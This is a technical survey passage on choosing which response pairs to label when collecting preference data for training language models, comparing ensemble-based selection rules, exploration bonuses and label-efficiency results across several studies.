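### Choosing among responses from many language models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* applies similar rules for a different purpose, which is to build a preference dataset that developers can use to train any reward model or policy. The learner's own reward model is therefore only a tool for choosing pairs. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt once. For each prompt, the pipeline chooses two of the 30 responses and has them judged.

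The judge is a Qwen3 language model with 235 billion parameters. It scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. On one benchmark, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

The learner's reward model is an ENN with 20 small heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A training penalty keeps the heads' scores at a common level. The learner gives each response an interval, which is the average of the heads' scores plus or minus one or two standard deviations. It updates the heads after every 64 prompts.

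The researchers compared nine selection rules. Four of them use no reward model:

- Random choice takes any two responses.
- The original UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no judge.

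The other five use the intervals. Infomax selects the pair whose preference probability has the widest range. Double Thompson sampling draws a reward for each response at random from its interval, picks the response with the highest draw, and repeats this to pick the second response. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead draw one head and use it to score every response, which preserves the heads' information about how responses compare with each other. MaxMinLCB first picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival, then pairs it with the rival it is least certain to beat.

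The remaining two are new and aim for pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks the best response under one random draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other.

In the four-response example, the one-standard-deviation interval is 2 to 3 for A and B and −4 to −1 for C and D. Infomax again selects C and D, and double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB select A and B. The two new rules pair a good response with a poor one, such as A with C. All four members already predict the outcome of that comparison with at least 95% confidence, so its label provides almost no information about the reward model.

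The researchers tested each rule on four sets of prompts: about 60,000 from UltraFeedback, 80,000 from a Skywork dataset, the two sets combined, and 272,000 from the Tulu 3 project. They trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also tuned a policy with DPO and averaged its scores on benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat quality. The reward model and the policy both started from the same Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The gains below are in points out of 100 over that starting model, averaged over the four prompt sets.

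| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 27.6 | 4.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 32.8 | 12.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Infomax | 2 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 22.4 | 1.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 30.6 | 10.6 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 31.9 | 10.9 |

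For reward modelling, MaxMin had the highest average, but it needs 30 judgements per prompt. Among the rules that need only two, DeltaUCB was the best overall and came first on three of the four prompt sets. On the Skywork and combined prompts, the datasets' original pairs produced a better reward model than pairs chosen by any of the nine rules.

DeltaQwen was best for tuning the policy with DPO on three prompt sets, and MaxMin was best on the fourth. Among the rules that use uncertainty, double reversed Thompson sampling led on two sets and DeltaUCB on the other two. Policies tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from those two rules outperformed policies tuned on 60,000 pairs from random choice, infomax or double Thompson sampling. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset.

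The general chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for much of the policy gain. Without it, the gains on the UltraFeedback prompts are 8.3 points for double reversed Thompson sampling, 7.7 for DeltaQwen and 3.6 for random choice. Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaQwen still beat random choice, but their order reverses, and the gap between them is smaller than the 0.8 points that the researchers treat as meaningful.

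The policy result held up in repeated runs, but the reward-model result is in doubt. With five random seeds on the UltraFeedback prompts, double reversed Thompson sampling improved the policy by 11.4 points and DeltaUCB by 10.1, compared with 4.6 for random choice. They improved the reward model by 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice and less than the 31.2 and 33.9 in the main results. DeltaUCB's drop is about five times the standard deviation between seeds, so the repeated runs may have used other settings. The researchers also tuned each rule's settings on the same benchmarks that they report, which probably makes the main results look better than they should. The evidence that uncertainty helped to train a better reward model in this pipeline is therefore weak.

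### Why double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice

Double Thompson sampling selected good responses, which the judge scored 4.72 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.04 for randomly chosen ones. But the preferred response in its pairs averaged 4.86 and the rejected one 4.58, a difference of only 0.27. The difference was 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for double reversed Thompson sampling. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, so a pair of excellent responses teaches the policy to avoid one of them because of a slight and possibly mistaken difference.

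Infomax's problem was that it mostly selected responses from small, older language models, whose quality varied so much from prompt to prompt that the heads couldn't predict it. Even the preferred responses in its pairs averaged only 3.67, so a policy trained to imitate them gains little. The pairs were still about as good as random ones for training a reward model, which needs examples of poor responses.

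In both experiments, the usefulness of a comparison depended on what the developers did with the label. In the Gemini Nano experiment, they used labels only to train the reward model that then picked among responses, so it was useful to learn which of two good responses was better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the pair became a training example for the policy, so its two responses mattered as much as the label.

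The large-difference rules therefore provide little evidence that disagreement identifies the labels worth collecting. When the difference in quality is large, the judge's verdict is easy to predict, and DeltaQwen gave the best DPO results without any verdicts. Using the reward model did come close to MaxMin's results with two judgements per prompt instead of 30. It also worked more reliably than DeltaQwen when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar tuning methods, IPO and SimPO. With IPO, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 15.8 points and DeltaQwen gained 9.8. With SimPO, they gained 18.1 and 14.5.

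Random choice was a much stronger baseline with these methods, at 12.3 and 16.6 points. Double Thompson sampling was also competitive under IPO, at 12.8 points, so its poor result with DPO does not extend to every tuning method. Infomax made the IPO-trained policy far worse than the starting model.

*Active Learning for Sample-Efficient RLHF* (Schneider, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a student project that preceded *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that double Thompson sampling helped. It used responses from 16 language models, some as small as 135 million parameters, and a simpler judge that gave one overall score. A reward model trained on pairs from double Thompson sampling scored 63.1 on the original RewardBench, compared with 57.3 for random pairs. The corresponding tuned policies scored 70.5 and 69.5 on instruction following, a difference small enough to be noise. The two studies differ in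 their language models, judge and benchmark, so it is unclear which change reversed the result. The simpler judge matched the original UltraFeedback verdicts only 44% of the time, contradicted them 20% of the time and called the rest ties.

The gain also depends on which models generate the responses. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted the responses to the 15 largest models, the policy gain from double reversed Thompson sampling fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the 15 smallest models it was 7.3, and with the five largest and five smallest it was 9.0. The rule needs some clearly worse responses to pair with the good ones, and a single policy may not produce enough of them. This could be one reason Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from a rule that also selects for large reward gaps, since all their candidate responses came from the policy they were training.

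## Exploration when the language model is updated as labels arrive

In the Gemini Nano experiment, the language model wrote the same kinds of responses after 30,000 labels as it did at the start. If the model instead learns while people are labelling, its responses improve and it writes fewer of the kinds that labellers reject. A pair chosen only because the reward models disagree about it is then more likely to be worth labelling, because the language model might give either response to a user.

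Suppose a policy writes two kinds of poor response, and the reward models disagree strongly about which is worse. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across members, so it will choose these two whenever both are among the candidates. If each kind makes up 25% of the policy's responses, both appear among 16 candidates 98% of the time. After training has cut each kind to 2%, both appear only 7% of the time, and infomax usually chooses among better responses.

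### Four algorithms with the same labeller

Asghari and colleagues tested exploration with a learning policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It had already learned from example responses but not from preferences. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and the Gemini simulator compared one pair of responses to each prompt. They compared four algorithms:

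| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the labeller | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | After all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Two random responses | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 labels |

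For evaluation, the trained policy and the starting policy each answered 1,000 new prompts, always taking the most likely next token. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer. When gathering labels, the learner instead sampled from the five most likely tokens at each step, so that responses to the same prompt would differ.

Periodic retraining is a common compromise between the offline and online approaches, but each round requires a new reward model and a new policy. The first retraining came after 25,600 labels, so the periodic algorithm was the same as the offline one until then.

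The online algorithm adjusts the reward model and the policy slightly after each batch. It first updates the reward model on the 64 new labels. The policy then learns from the labelled pairs and from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16 generated for each prompt. It also learns from 64 further prompts that nobody labels, using the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses to each. The algorithm therefore generates 32 responses for every label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels.

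### The nudge that prevents collapse

For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's preference probability, and the bracket is the reinforcement signal, which makes the policy more likely to produce $y$ when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. The last term, with strength $\beta$, pulls the policy towards an anchor $\bar\pi$, a moving average of the policy's past weights. Because this anchor follows the policy, it mainly limits how fast the policy moves, whereas the usual fixed reference model limits how far it can move in total.

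Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7, the two signals without the nudge are 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages the better response more than it discourages the worse one.

Without the nudge, the win rate rose for several batches and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and keeping an earlier version of the policy avoided its effects, but both gave worse final results than the nudge.

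Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that the learner samples only from the five most likely tokens. If it sampled from the policy's full distribution, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average, because the average of $\nabla\ln\pi$ over a policy's own samples is zero. When it samples from only five tokens with total probability $Z$, the average is $\nabla\ln Z$, so the nudge raises $Z$. This would keep probability from moving to tokens that the learner never samples and the reward model therefore never scores. The experiment shows that the nudge prevents the collapse, but it does not test this explanation.

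### A hundred reward functions on one network

For information-directed exploration, Asghari and colleagues turned the reward model into an epistemic neural network. One small head on a copy of the language model produces the main reward estimate. They added 100 fixed random heads and 100 trainable ones, which form an ensemble with randomized prior functions. Member $k$'s reward is the main estimate plus the outputs of the $k$th fixed head and the $k$th trainable head. They report that this increases the number of parameters by well under 5%.

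Each batch of labels first updates the main head and the whole network beneath it, as in the online algorithm. The trainable heads then learn from the same labels while the rest of the network stays frozen. Unlike the frozen network in the Gemini Nano experiment, this network can learn new distinctions between responses, although the heads cannot disagree about a distinction until the features represent it. The fixed heads' outputs also drift as the features change, and the trainable heads have to keep cancelling that drift. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the drift.

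For each prompt, the learner applies infomax to the 120 pairs that its 16 responses form.

One example prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling it would provide almost no information. The highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different judgements. However, Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the reward model's initial weights, before any labels. At that stage the heads are random functions of the features, so they disagree most about responses whose features differ most. Early in training, infomax therefore mainly picks dissimilar responses.

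### What came from updating and what came from choosing

Asghari and colleagues report that information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. The online algorithm also did much better than the offline one, and choosing pairs by uncertainty brought a further large gain. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from all the differences between the full algorithm and offline training, and they don't give a separate ratio for each.

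The online and information-directed algorithms differ mainly in how they choose pairs, so comparing them tests the effect of that choice. Both generate 16 responses from a policy that learns in the same way. The online algorithm chooses a random pair for humans to label, while the information-directed algorithm chooses the pair with the most disagreement among reward models. The information-directed algorithm also has a larger main head, but a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

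The gap between the offline and online algorithms is harder to interpret. Besides fresh responses, the online algorithm has the nudge, extra unlabelled prompts, and a policy that learns from the best and worst of 16 responses instead of two random ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from making better use of the reward model rather than from better labels. On the other hand, Asghari and colleagues tuned the design of all four algorithms and let the offline one keep its best intermediate policy.

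Liu and colleagues, who proposed choosing one response by Thompson sampling and the other by infomax, provide a separate estimate of how much choosing the pairs adds. They built that rule into an algorithm called SEA (sample-efficient alignment), which uses an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network and trains the policy with a direct method such as DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generates candidate responses and the rule selects a pair. The labeller judges a fixed proportion of the pairs, and a randomly chosen ensemble member labels the rest. These synthetic labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on its own labels would make it more confident without adding information.

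The synthetic labels are also supposed to help exploration. A policy that learns only from real labels may stop producing responses that just one member rates highly, so the learner could never test whether that member is right. Training the policy on individual members' labels keeps such responses among the candidates.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising Reddit posts, with policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the labeller. SEA matched the win rate of passive online DPO with between a fifth and a half of the labels. That method also updates the policy after every batch, so this saving excludes the gain from updating. If choosing pairs saved as much in the Gemma experiment, the other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is only a rough guess, because the tasks and policy training differ and SEA also benefits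 from its synthetic labels.

In their tests on the smallest policy, choosing pairs with the ensemble beat passive choice, and adding synthetic labels improved the policy further. When they kept the policy fixed and used the ensemble only to pick the best of several responses, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, performance stopped improving once the reward model had learned what it could. A fixed policy therefore limits how much labels can improve performance, however well the learner chooses them.

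SEA also kept its advantage with IPO and SLiC, two other direct methods, and when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the labeller. The results were more erratic with GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues attribute to randomness in its judgments. Human judgments are random too, so results could also be more erratic with human labellers.

### Why infomax did better with a learning policy

Infomax did clearly worse than double Thompson sampling in the Gemini Nano experiment, but Asghari and colleagues chose it for their best algorithm. They did not compare the two rules, so their results show that infomax beats random choice when the policy is also learning, but not that it beats double Thompson sampling.

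Liu and colleagues tested three rules inside SEA while the policy kept learning: versions of infomax and double Thompson sampling, and their own combination of the two. Infomax improved the policy faster than double Thompson sampling, even though their version used the variance of the score gap instead of the preference probability and so could sometimes pick a pair whose winner was already clear. The combination did best. Double Thompson sampling was better only in the quality of the responses it showed to the labeller, which matters when the labellers are users.

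There is therefore direct evidence that the ranking can reverse when the policy learns, but the reasons remain conjecture. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling picks two responses of similar quality, which produce only a small update under DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found a similar weakness with DPO. That explanation is weaker for the Gemma experiment, where the policy also learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and so did not depend on the labelled pair for a strong signal.

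Another plausible reason is that a learning policy stops producing poor responses. This would explain why infomax started well with the fixed Gemini Nano policy and then fell behind, since after the early rounds it may have kept selecting poor responses that the policy went on producing. A learning policy also produces new kinds of response, so there is always something relevant left to learn. A direct test would run both rules with a fixed policy and a learning one and keep everything else the same. Neither team ran this test.

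The number of candidates may matter as well. If two kinds of poor response each make up 2% of a policy's output, both appear among 100 candidates 75% of the time, but among 16 candidates only 7% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 100 candidates, which gave infomax many more chances to pick an unhelpful pair. They also estimated the variance from ten heads, and such an estimate has a typical relative error of 47%, compared with 14% for 100 heads. Because 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs, a rule that picks the pair with the largest estimated variance will often choose one whose estimate is high by chance.

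Finally, the two experiments used the reward model differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed it to identify the single best response, which suits double Thompson sampling. In the Gemma experiment, it also had to rank the worst responses, because the policy learned to avoid them. Infomax collects labels across the whole range of responses, which could be an advantage, but Asghari and colleagues did not test this separately.

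The success of the combined rule suggests that pure infomax is not the best choice even when the policy is being updated. Asghari and colleagues list developing a better exploration algorithm as future work.

### Exploration bonuses without an ensemble

A learner can also explore without measuring disagreement. It changes the policy's training objective, rather than choosing which responses to compare, so that the policy itself produces untried responses.

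Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show why a policy may need this push. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses and the policy starts with a very low probability of producing the better one. Online DPO, which labels whatever the policy happens to produce, may never see the better response. For some starting policies, they prove that it has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best result for at least

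$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is about 260 rounds when $\tau$ is 0.02 and about 134,000 when it is 0.01. A weak penalty allows the policy to move a long way, but passive sampling may not discover where it should go.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. It trains the policy to minimise

$$\alpha\sum_i\ln\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\ln\sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\pi(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

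The second sum is ordinary DPO. The reward that the policy implies is $r_\pi = \tau\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses. In each comparison, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. The first sum, with strength $\alpha$, lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, so the total probability of other responses rises.

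Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. Labellers have found A and B equally good and have not seen C. The DPO term depends only on the gap between A and B, so it is the same for a policy that keeps C at 2% and one that gives C 60% and the others 20% each. The added term is lower for the second policy, so training favours it. That policy will soon produce C, and a label will show whether C should have the higher probability. If labellers reject C, the DPO term will lower its probability again.

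This approach, which researchers call optimism, treats an untried response as good until a label shows otherwise. It needs no extra networks, but it does not estimate how informative a label would be. It pushes the policy away from the reference model's responses whether or not the alternatives are worth exploring.

Xie and colleagues prove that their method, XPO, finds a nearly optimal policy with a reasonable number of labels under certain conditions, even if the starting policy rarely produces good responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. The gain was less reliable when Liu and colleagues tested XPO with updates after every batch. XPO did slightly better than passive online DPO with the 1-billion-parameter policy and worse with the two larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini provided the labels, XPO did better than the passive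 method, but SEA beat XPO in every setting.

Value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO), by Cen and colleagues, puts the optimism into the reward instead. Singhal and colleagues describe it as adding the highest value any policy could achieve, after the usual penalty, to the objective for fitting the reward. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the learner then favours the one with the highest achievable value, and the policy tries responses that this function scores highly. Xie and colleagues note that VPO's theoretical guarantee covers only linear reward models and that the number of labels it requires can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

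Another family of methods uses counts. A response that the learner has tried $n$ times receives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which favors responses it has rarely tried. Exact counts don't help with text, because a policy rarely writes the same long response twice. COPO, by Bai and colleagues, instead estimates counts with a small network. Each time a response appears, the network is trained to predict a fresh set of random coin flips, scored as 1 or −1. The best prediction for a response seen $n$ times is the average of its $n$ flips, whose mean square is $1/n$. The size of the prediction therefore gives an estimate of the count, which similar responses share.

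When Singhal and colleagues adapted COPO for their own experiments, a counting network trained once on 5,000 of the initial policy's responses worked slightly better than one they kept updating. The fixed network couldn't account for what the policy tried later, so at least in that adaptation, the bonus seems to have mostly rewarded text unlike the initial policy's.

Counts and optimism do not distinguish responses that are merely new from those that people would find hard to judge or that the reward model already scores accurately. An ensemble can make some of these distinctions, but it requires more computation.

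### Asking for a label only when the ensemble disagrees

The methods above collect a label for every prompt or for a fixed proportion of prompts. In AERO, which Singhal and colleagues built on SEA, the current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 ensemble members votes for its favourite. AERO uses the entropy of these votes to decide which prompts need a label. In an audit of one run, the votes on a typical prompt were about as divided as a 17-to-3 split, and the members were unanimous on at least a tenth of the prompts.

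AERO splits every batch of 128 prompts into a high group and a low group. It uses Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, to find the threshold $t$ that maximises

$$w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big(u_0(t)-u_1(t)\big)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average vote entropies. For five prompts with entropies of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the best split puts the last two in the high group. Across three runs on the smallest model, the share of a batch in the high group ranged from 19% to 66%.

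For prompts in the high group, the learner draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest. It pairs this with the response whose score gap from it varies most across members, and sends the pair to the labeller. For prompts in the low group, it takes the pair whose winner the ensemble is most confident about and uses the ensemble's prediction as the label. As in SEA, these synthetic labels train the policy but never the ensemble. The learner trains the ensemble on 1,024 ordinary labels before starting this procedure.

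Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, passive online DPO and their adapted version of COPO. The table shows the number of labels each method used and the final policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the policy's answers with a fixed set.

| Method | Llama 1B: labels | Llama 1B: win rate | Qwen 1.5B: labels | Qwen 1.5B: win rate | Llama 8B: labels | Llama 8B: win rate |
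|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 8.1% | 0 | 10.1% | 0 | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.8% | 64,000 | 12.9% | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| Adapted COPO | 64,000 | 11.1% | 64,000 | 12.5% | 38,400 | 38.9% |
| SEA | 45,300 | 11.5% | 45,300 | 14.2% | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| AERO | 27,300 | 11.7% | 31,500 | 15.3% | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well on all three models. Its lead on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model is within the margin of error, and the results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from a single run. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with AERO and online DPO scored too close to each other and to the starting policy to rank the three. The label savings are therefore better established than any improvement in the final policy.

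Singhal and colleagues tested whether disagreement was responsible by sending the same share of prompts to the labeller but picking them at random. Over three runs, random selection gave a lower average win rate at every number of labels, so choosing prompts by disagreement helped beyond the benefit of using fewer labels.

The threshold looks far from optimal. When the labeller judged only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement, the policy won 66.2% of comparisons with the starting model after 10,400 labels. With Otsu's threshold, it won 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000. The 15% result is from one run, and differences of a point or two are probably noise, but the comparison suggests that most of the labels AERO requested added little. Otsu's method sets the threshold by finding a natural gap in the scores, regardless of how useful the labels are.

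An ensemble's members can agree and still be wrong. In the audit, Singhal and colleagues asked the labeller about all 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself, and the ensemble was right on 76.4%. These were the pairs it was most confident about, for prompts on which its members mostly agreed. The labeller was a deterministic reward model, so label noise can't explain the errors, but errors shared by the ensemble's members could. The policy still improved, presumably because labels that are right about three times out of four push it in the right direction on average.

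AERO also needs more computing than passive online DPO. Over three runs on the smallest model, it generated ten times as many responses and took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, but it used 81,800 labels instead of 192,000. It saved about 1,200 labels per extra GPU-hour, which would save money at almost any price for human labels.

A single reward model can make the same kind of decision. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a reward model that reads both responses together and predicts the gap between their scores. Their uncertainty estimate resembles that of a Bayesian last layer because it grows when a pair's features are unlike those of the training pairs. The reward model judges the pairs with low uncertainty, and DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before it answers, judges the others.

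The reward model was trained on 6,766 human comparisons. On RewardBench, it was right 87.3% of the time alone, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 92.3% of the time. Sending the judge only the 9.2% of pairs with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy to 89.2%, which closed 38% of the gap between the two models. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 87.5%. The advantage over random pairs was smaller on RM-Bench, a harder test on which the reward model was right only 68% of the time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs raised accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 70.0% for random pairs. The advantage was smaller because a weak reward model makes so many mistakes that even random pairs often need correcting.

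Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to tune an 8-billion-parameter policy. When about 18% of the comparisons went to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of its Arena-Hard matchups if those comparisons were chosen for uncertainty and 28.5% if they were chosen at random. With no judge, it won 28.1%. These gaps are small, and the results have no error bars.

The judge's verdicts were used directly to train the policy, but not to update the reward model. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty can identify predictions that need checking, but not that training on labels for those pairs would improve the reward model. Xu and colleagues describe retraining the reward model on the verdicts as a natural next step and suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

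Evaluating uncertain pairs also took between 1% and 50% longer for the same number of calls to DeepSeek-R1. This fits the warning by Kaufmann and colleagues that the most informative queries may be harder to answer.

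## Why some experiments find large label savings and others find none

In 2022, Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble from one language model and used disagreement among its members to choose comparisons, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The ensembles in later experiments shared even more, because their members were small heads on a single network. Still, Dwaracherla and colleagues in 2024 and Asghari and colleagues in 2026 reported label savings of about tenfold, and Melo and colleagues saved a third of the labels on the same kind of summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. A shared base model therefore can't fully explain the 2022 result.

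The four experiments also differ in most other ways:

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each label | 16 random pairs from a pool | All remaining pairs in a pool | Pairs from 100 new responses | Pairs from 16 new responses |
| Labeller | People, recorded earlier | People, recorded earlier | Simulated | Simulated |
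| Ensemble | Fine-tuned copies, each with its own half of the labels | Small networks on frozen features | Ten heads on frozen features | 100 heads on features that keep training |
| Base model | 417 million parameters | Up to 140 billion parameters | Gemini Nano | 9 billion parameters |
| Labels collected | Up to 4,096 | About 24,000 | About 40,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| Measure | Accuracy on random pairs | Log-likelihood on random pairs | Win rate of the best of 100 responses | Win rate of the tuned policy |
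| Baseline | Random pairs | Random pairs | Two random responses | Offline pipeline |
| Labels saved | None detected | 33% to 68% | About 90% | Over 90% |

### Label efficiency depends on the performance level

Let $n_A(w)$ be the smallest number of labels with which method A reaches performance $w$. The label efficiency of A relative to B is

$$E(w)=\frac{n_B(w)}{n_A(w)}.$$

A method that needs 33% fewer labels has an efficiency of 1.5, and one that needs 68% fewer has an efficiency of 3.1. The value belongs to one performance level, and the same two learning curves can give very different values at different levels. Suppose that the win rate after $n$ labels is $1-0.5\,(n/1000)^{-0.2}$ with random pairs and $1-0.5\,(n/1000)^{-0.3}$ with selected pairs:

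| Win rate | Labels with random pairs | Labels with selected pairs | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,050 | 2,100 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 12,900 | 5,500 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 97,700 | 21,200 | 4.6 |

A paper could report any of the three from one experiment. In a fixed pool, the efficiency eventually has to fall again, because both learners have the same data once humans have labelled every pair.

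Gleave and Irving compared accuracy after the same number of labels and did not report an efficiency. In such a comparison, a real saving in labels can appear as a tiny difference in accuracy. Their model reached 61.8% with all 92,858 labels. If 4,096 random labels had brought it to 58%, and accuracy grew evenly with each doubling of the data, each doubling would have added about 0.8 points. A rule with an efficiency of 1.5 would then have gained half a point at 4,096 labels. Even a tenfold efficiency would have gained only 2.8 points, which is within the three-point margin of error on their full-data accuracy.

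The 58% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if the model had learned nothing from the 4,096 labels, an efficiency of 1.5 would have gained only about 1.5 points. The 2022 result is therefore compatible with the saving Melo and colleagues found two years later. Gleave and Irving directly measured how well the ensemble's variance predicted error, and their result is better evidence that it did so poorly than that selection saves no labels.

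### What the experiments isolated

Several studies changed only the selection rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues gave infomax and double Thompson sampling the same kind of ensemble and found a large gap between them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also used one kind of ensemble for all its uncertainty-based rules, but infomax did about as well as random choice for training reward models. Good uncertainty estimates are therefore not enough, and the best rule depends on the setting.

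The type of ensemble does not explain the failure on the Reddit summaries. Melo and colleagues used small networks instead of fine-tuned copies, and selecting by disagreement also saved no labels until they spread each batch over different prompts. The size of their base model made little difference. But none of the four experiments repeated the same selection test with the heads replaced by fine-tuned copies or separately pretrained models.

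Dwaracherla and colleagues also controlled how much the heads differed. They pulled each head towards its own starting weights, scaled the heads' outputs by 0.1, 1 or 10, and kept the scale that gave each learner the best performance. Gleave and Irving relied on the differences produced by random final layers and resampled labels, without tuning them. Such tuning could matter as much as the architecture, but no experiment compared tuned and untuned diversity with the rest of the design fixed.

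It is hard to separate the effect of where the pairs come from and the effect of where the labels come from, because recorded human labels cover only a fixed pool of pairs, and newly generated responses have so far needed simulated labels. One could separate them by selecting from a fixed pool with simulated labels. Gleave and Irving could have done this with their oracle, but they used it to check the variance and did not repeat the selection test.

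Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule beat random choice both in accuracy and in picking the best of eight responses. At least in that experiment, the gain from selection did not depend on the measure.

Reported label savings seem to depend heavily on the strength of the baseline. Asghari and colleagues saved more than 90% of the labels against an offline pipeline. They put earlier gains at two- to fivefold, and SEA's gain over a passive method that also updated its policy after every batch was in that range. AERO, which used SEA as a baseline, had an efficiency of 1.4 to 1.7. Oh and colleagues, whose baseline was random pairs from a policy in training, found no consistent gain.

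This ordering mixes different models and tasks, and Oh and colleagues tested a rule that uses no ensemble and favours pairs with large gaps in implied reward. In one of their tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy learned to follow instructions with GPT-5 models as labellers. It won 53% to 58% of its comparisons with the starting policy after training on random pairs, but only 49% to 52% after training on selected pairs, so the selected pairs hardly improved it. They suggest that a well-pretrained policy already writes informative responses, so random pairs provide most of what there is to learn. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the result holds for models ten times that size.

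### How realistic simulated labellers are

In the language-model experiments, people labelled the pairs in advance or not at all. Christiano and colleagues sent pairs to people while their agents learned, but in robotics and Atari tasks, and they used simulated labels to test the selection rule on its own. The evidence that selection saves live human labels on text is therefore indirect, and much of it depends on how closely simulated labels match those people would give.

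The amount of noise in the 2024 simulator is realistic. When Dwaracherla and colleagues asked it about the same pair twice, it gave the same answer about 62% of the time on average. Human labellers agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. The figure also fixes the average information in a label. If $p$ is the probability that the simulator prefers the first response, the chance of two matching answers is

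$$p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2p(1-p),$$

so $p(1-p)$ averages 0.19, about three quarters of its maximum. Even a reward model that knew every probability exactly would predict the simulator's answers correctly at most 74% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that one person rarely changes their mind about the same pair, so they interpret the simulator as a pool of different raters. It also predicted 75.5% of the human labels in held-out data on helpfulness, so in that sense it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

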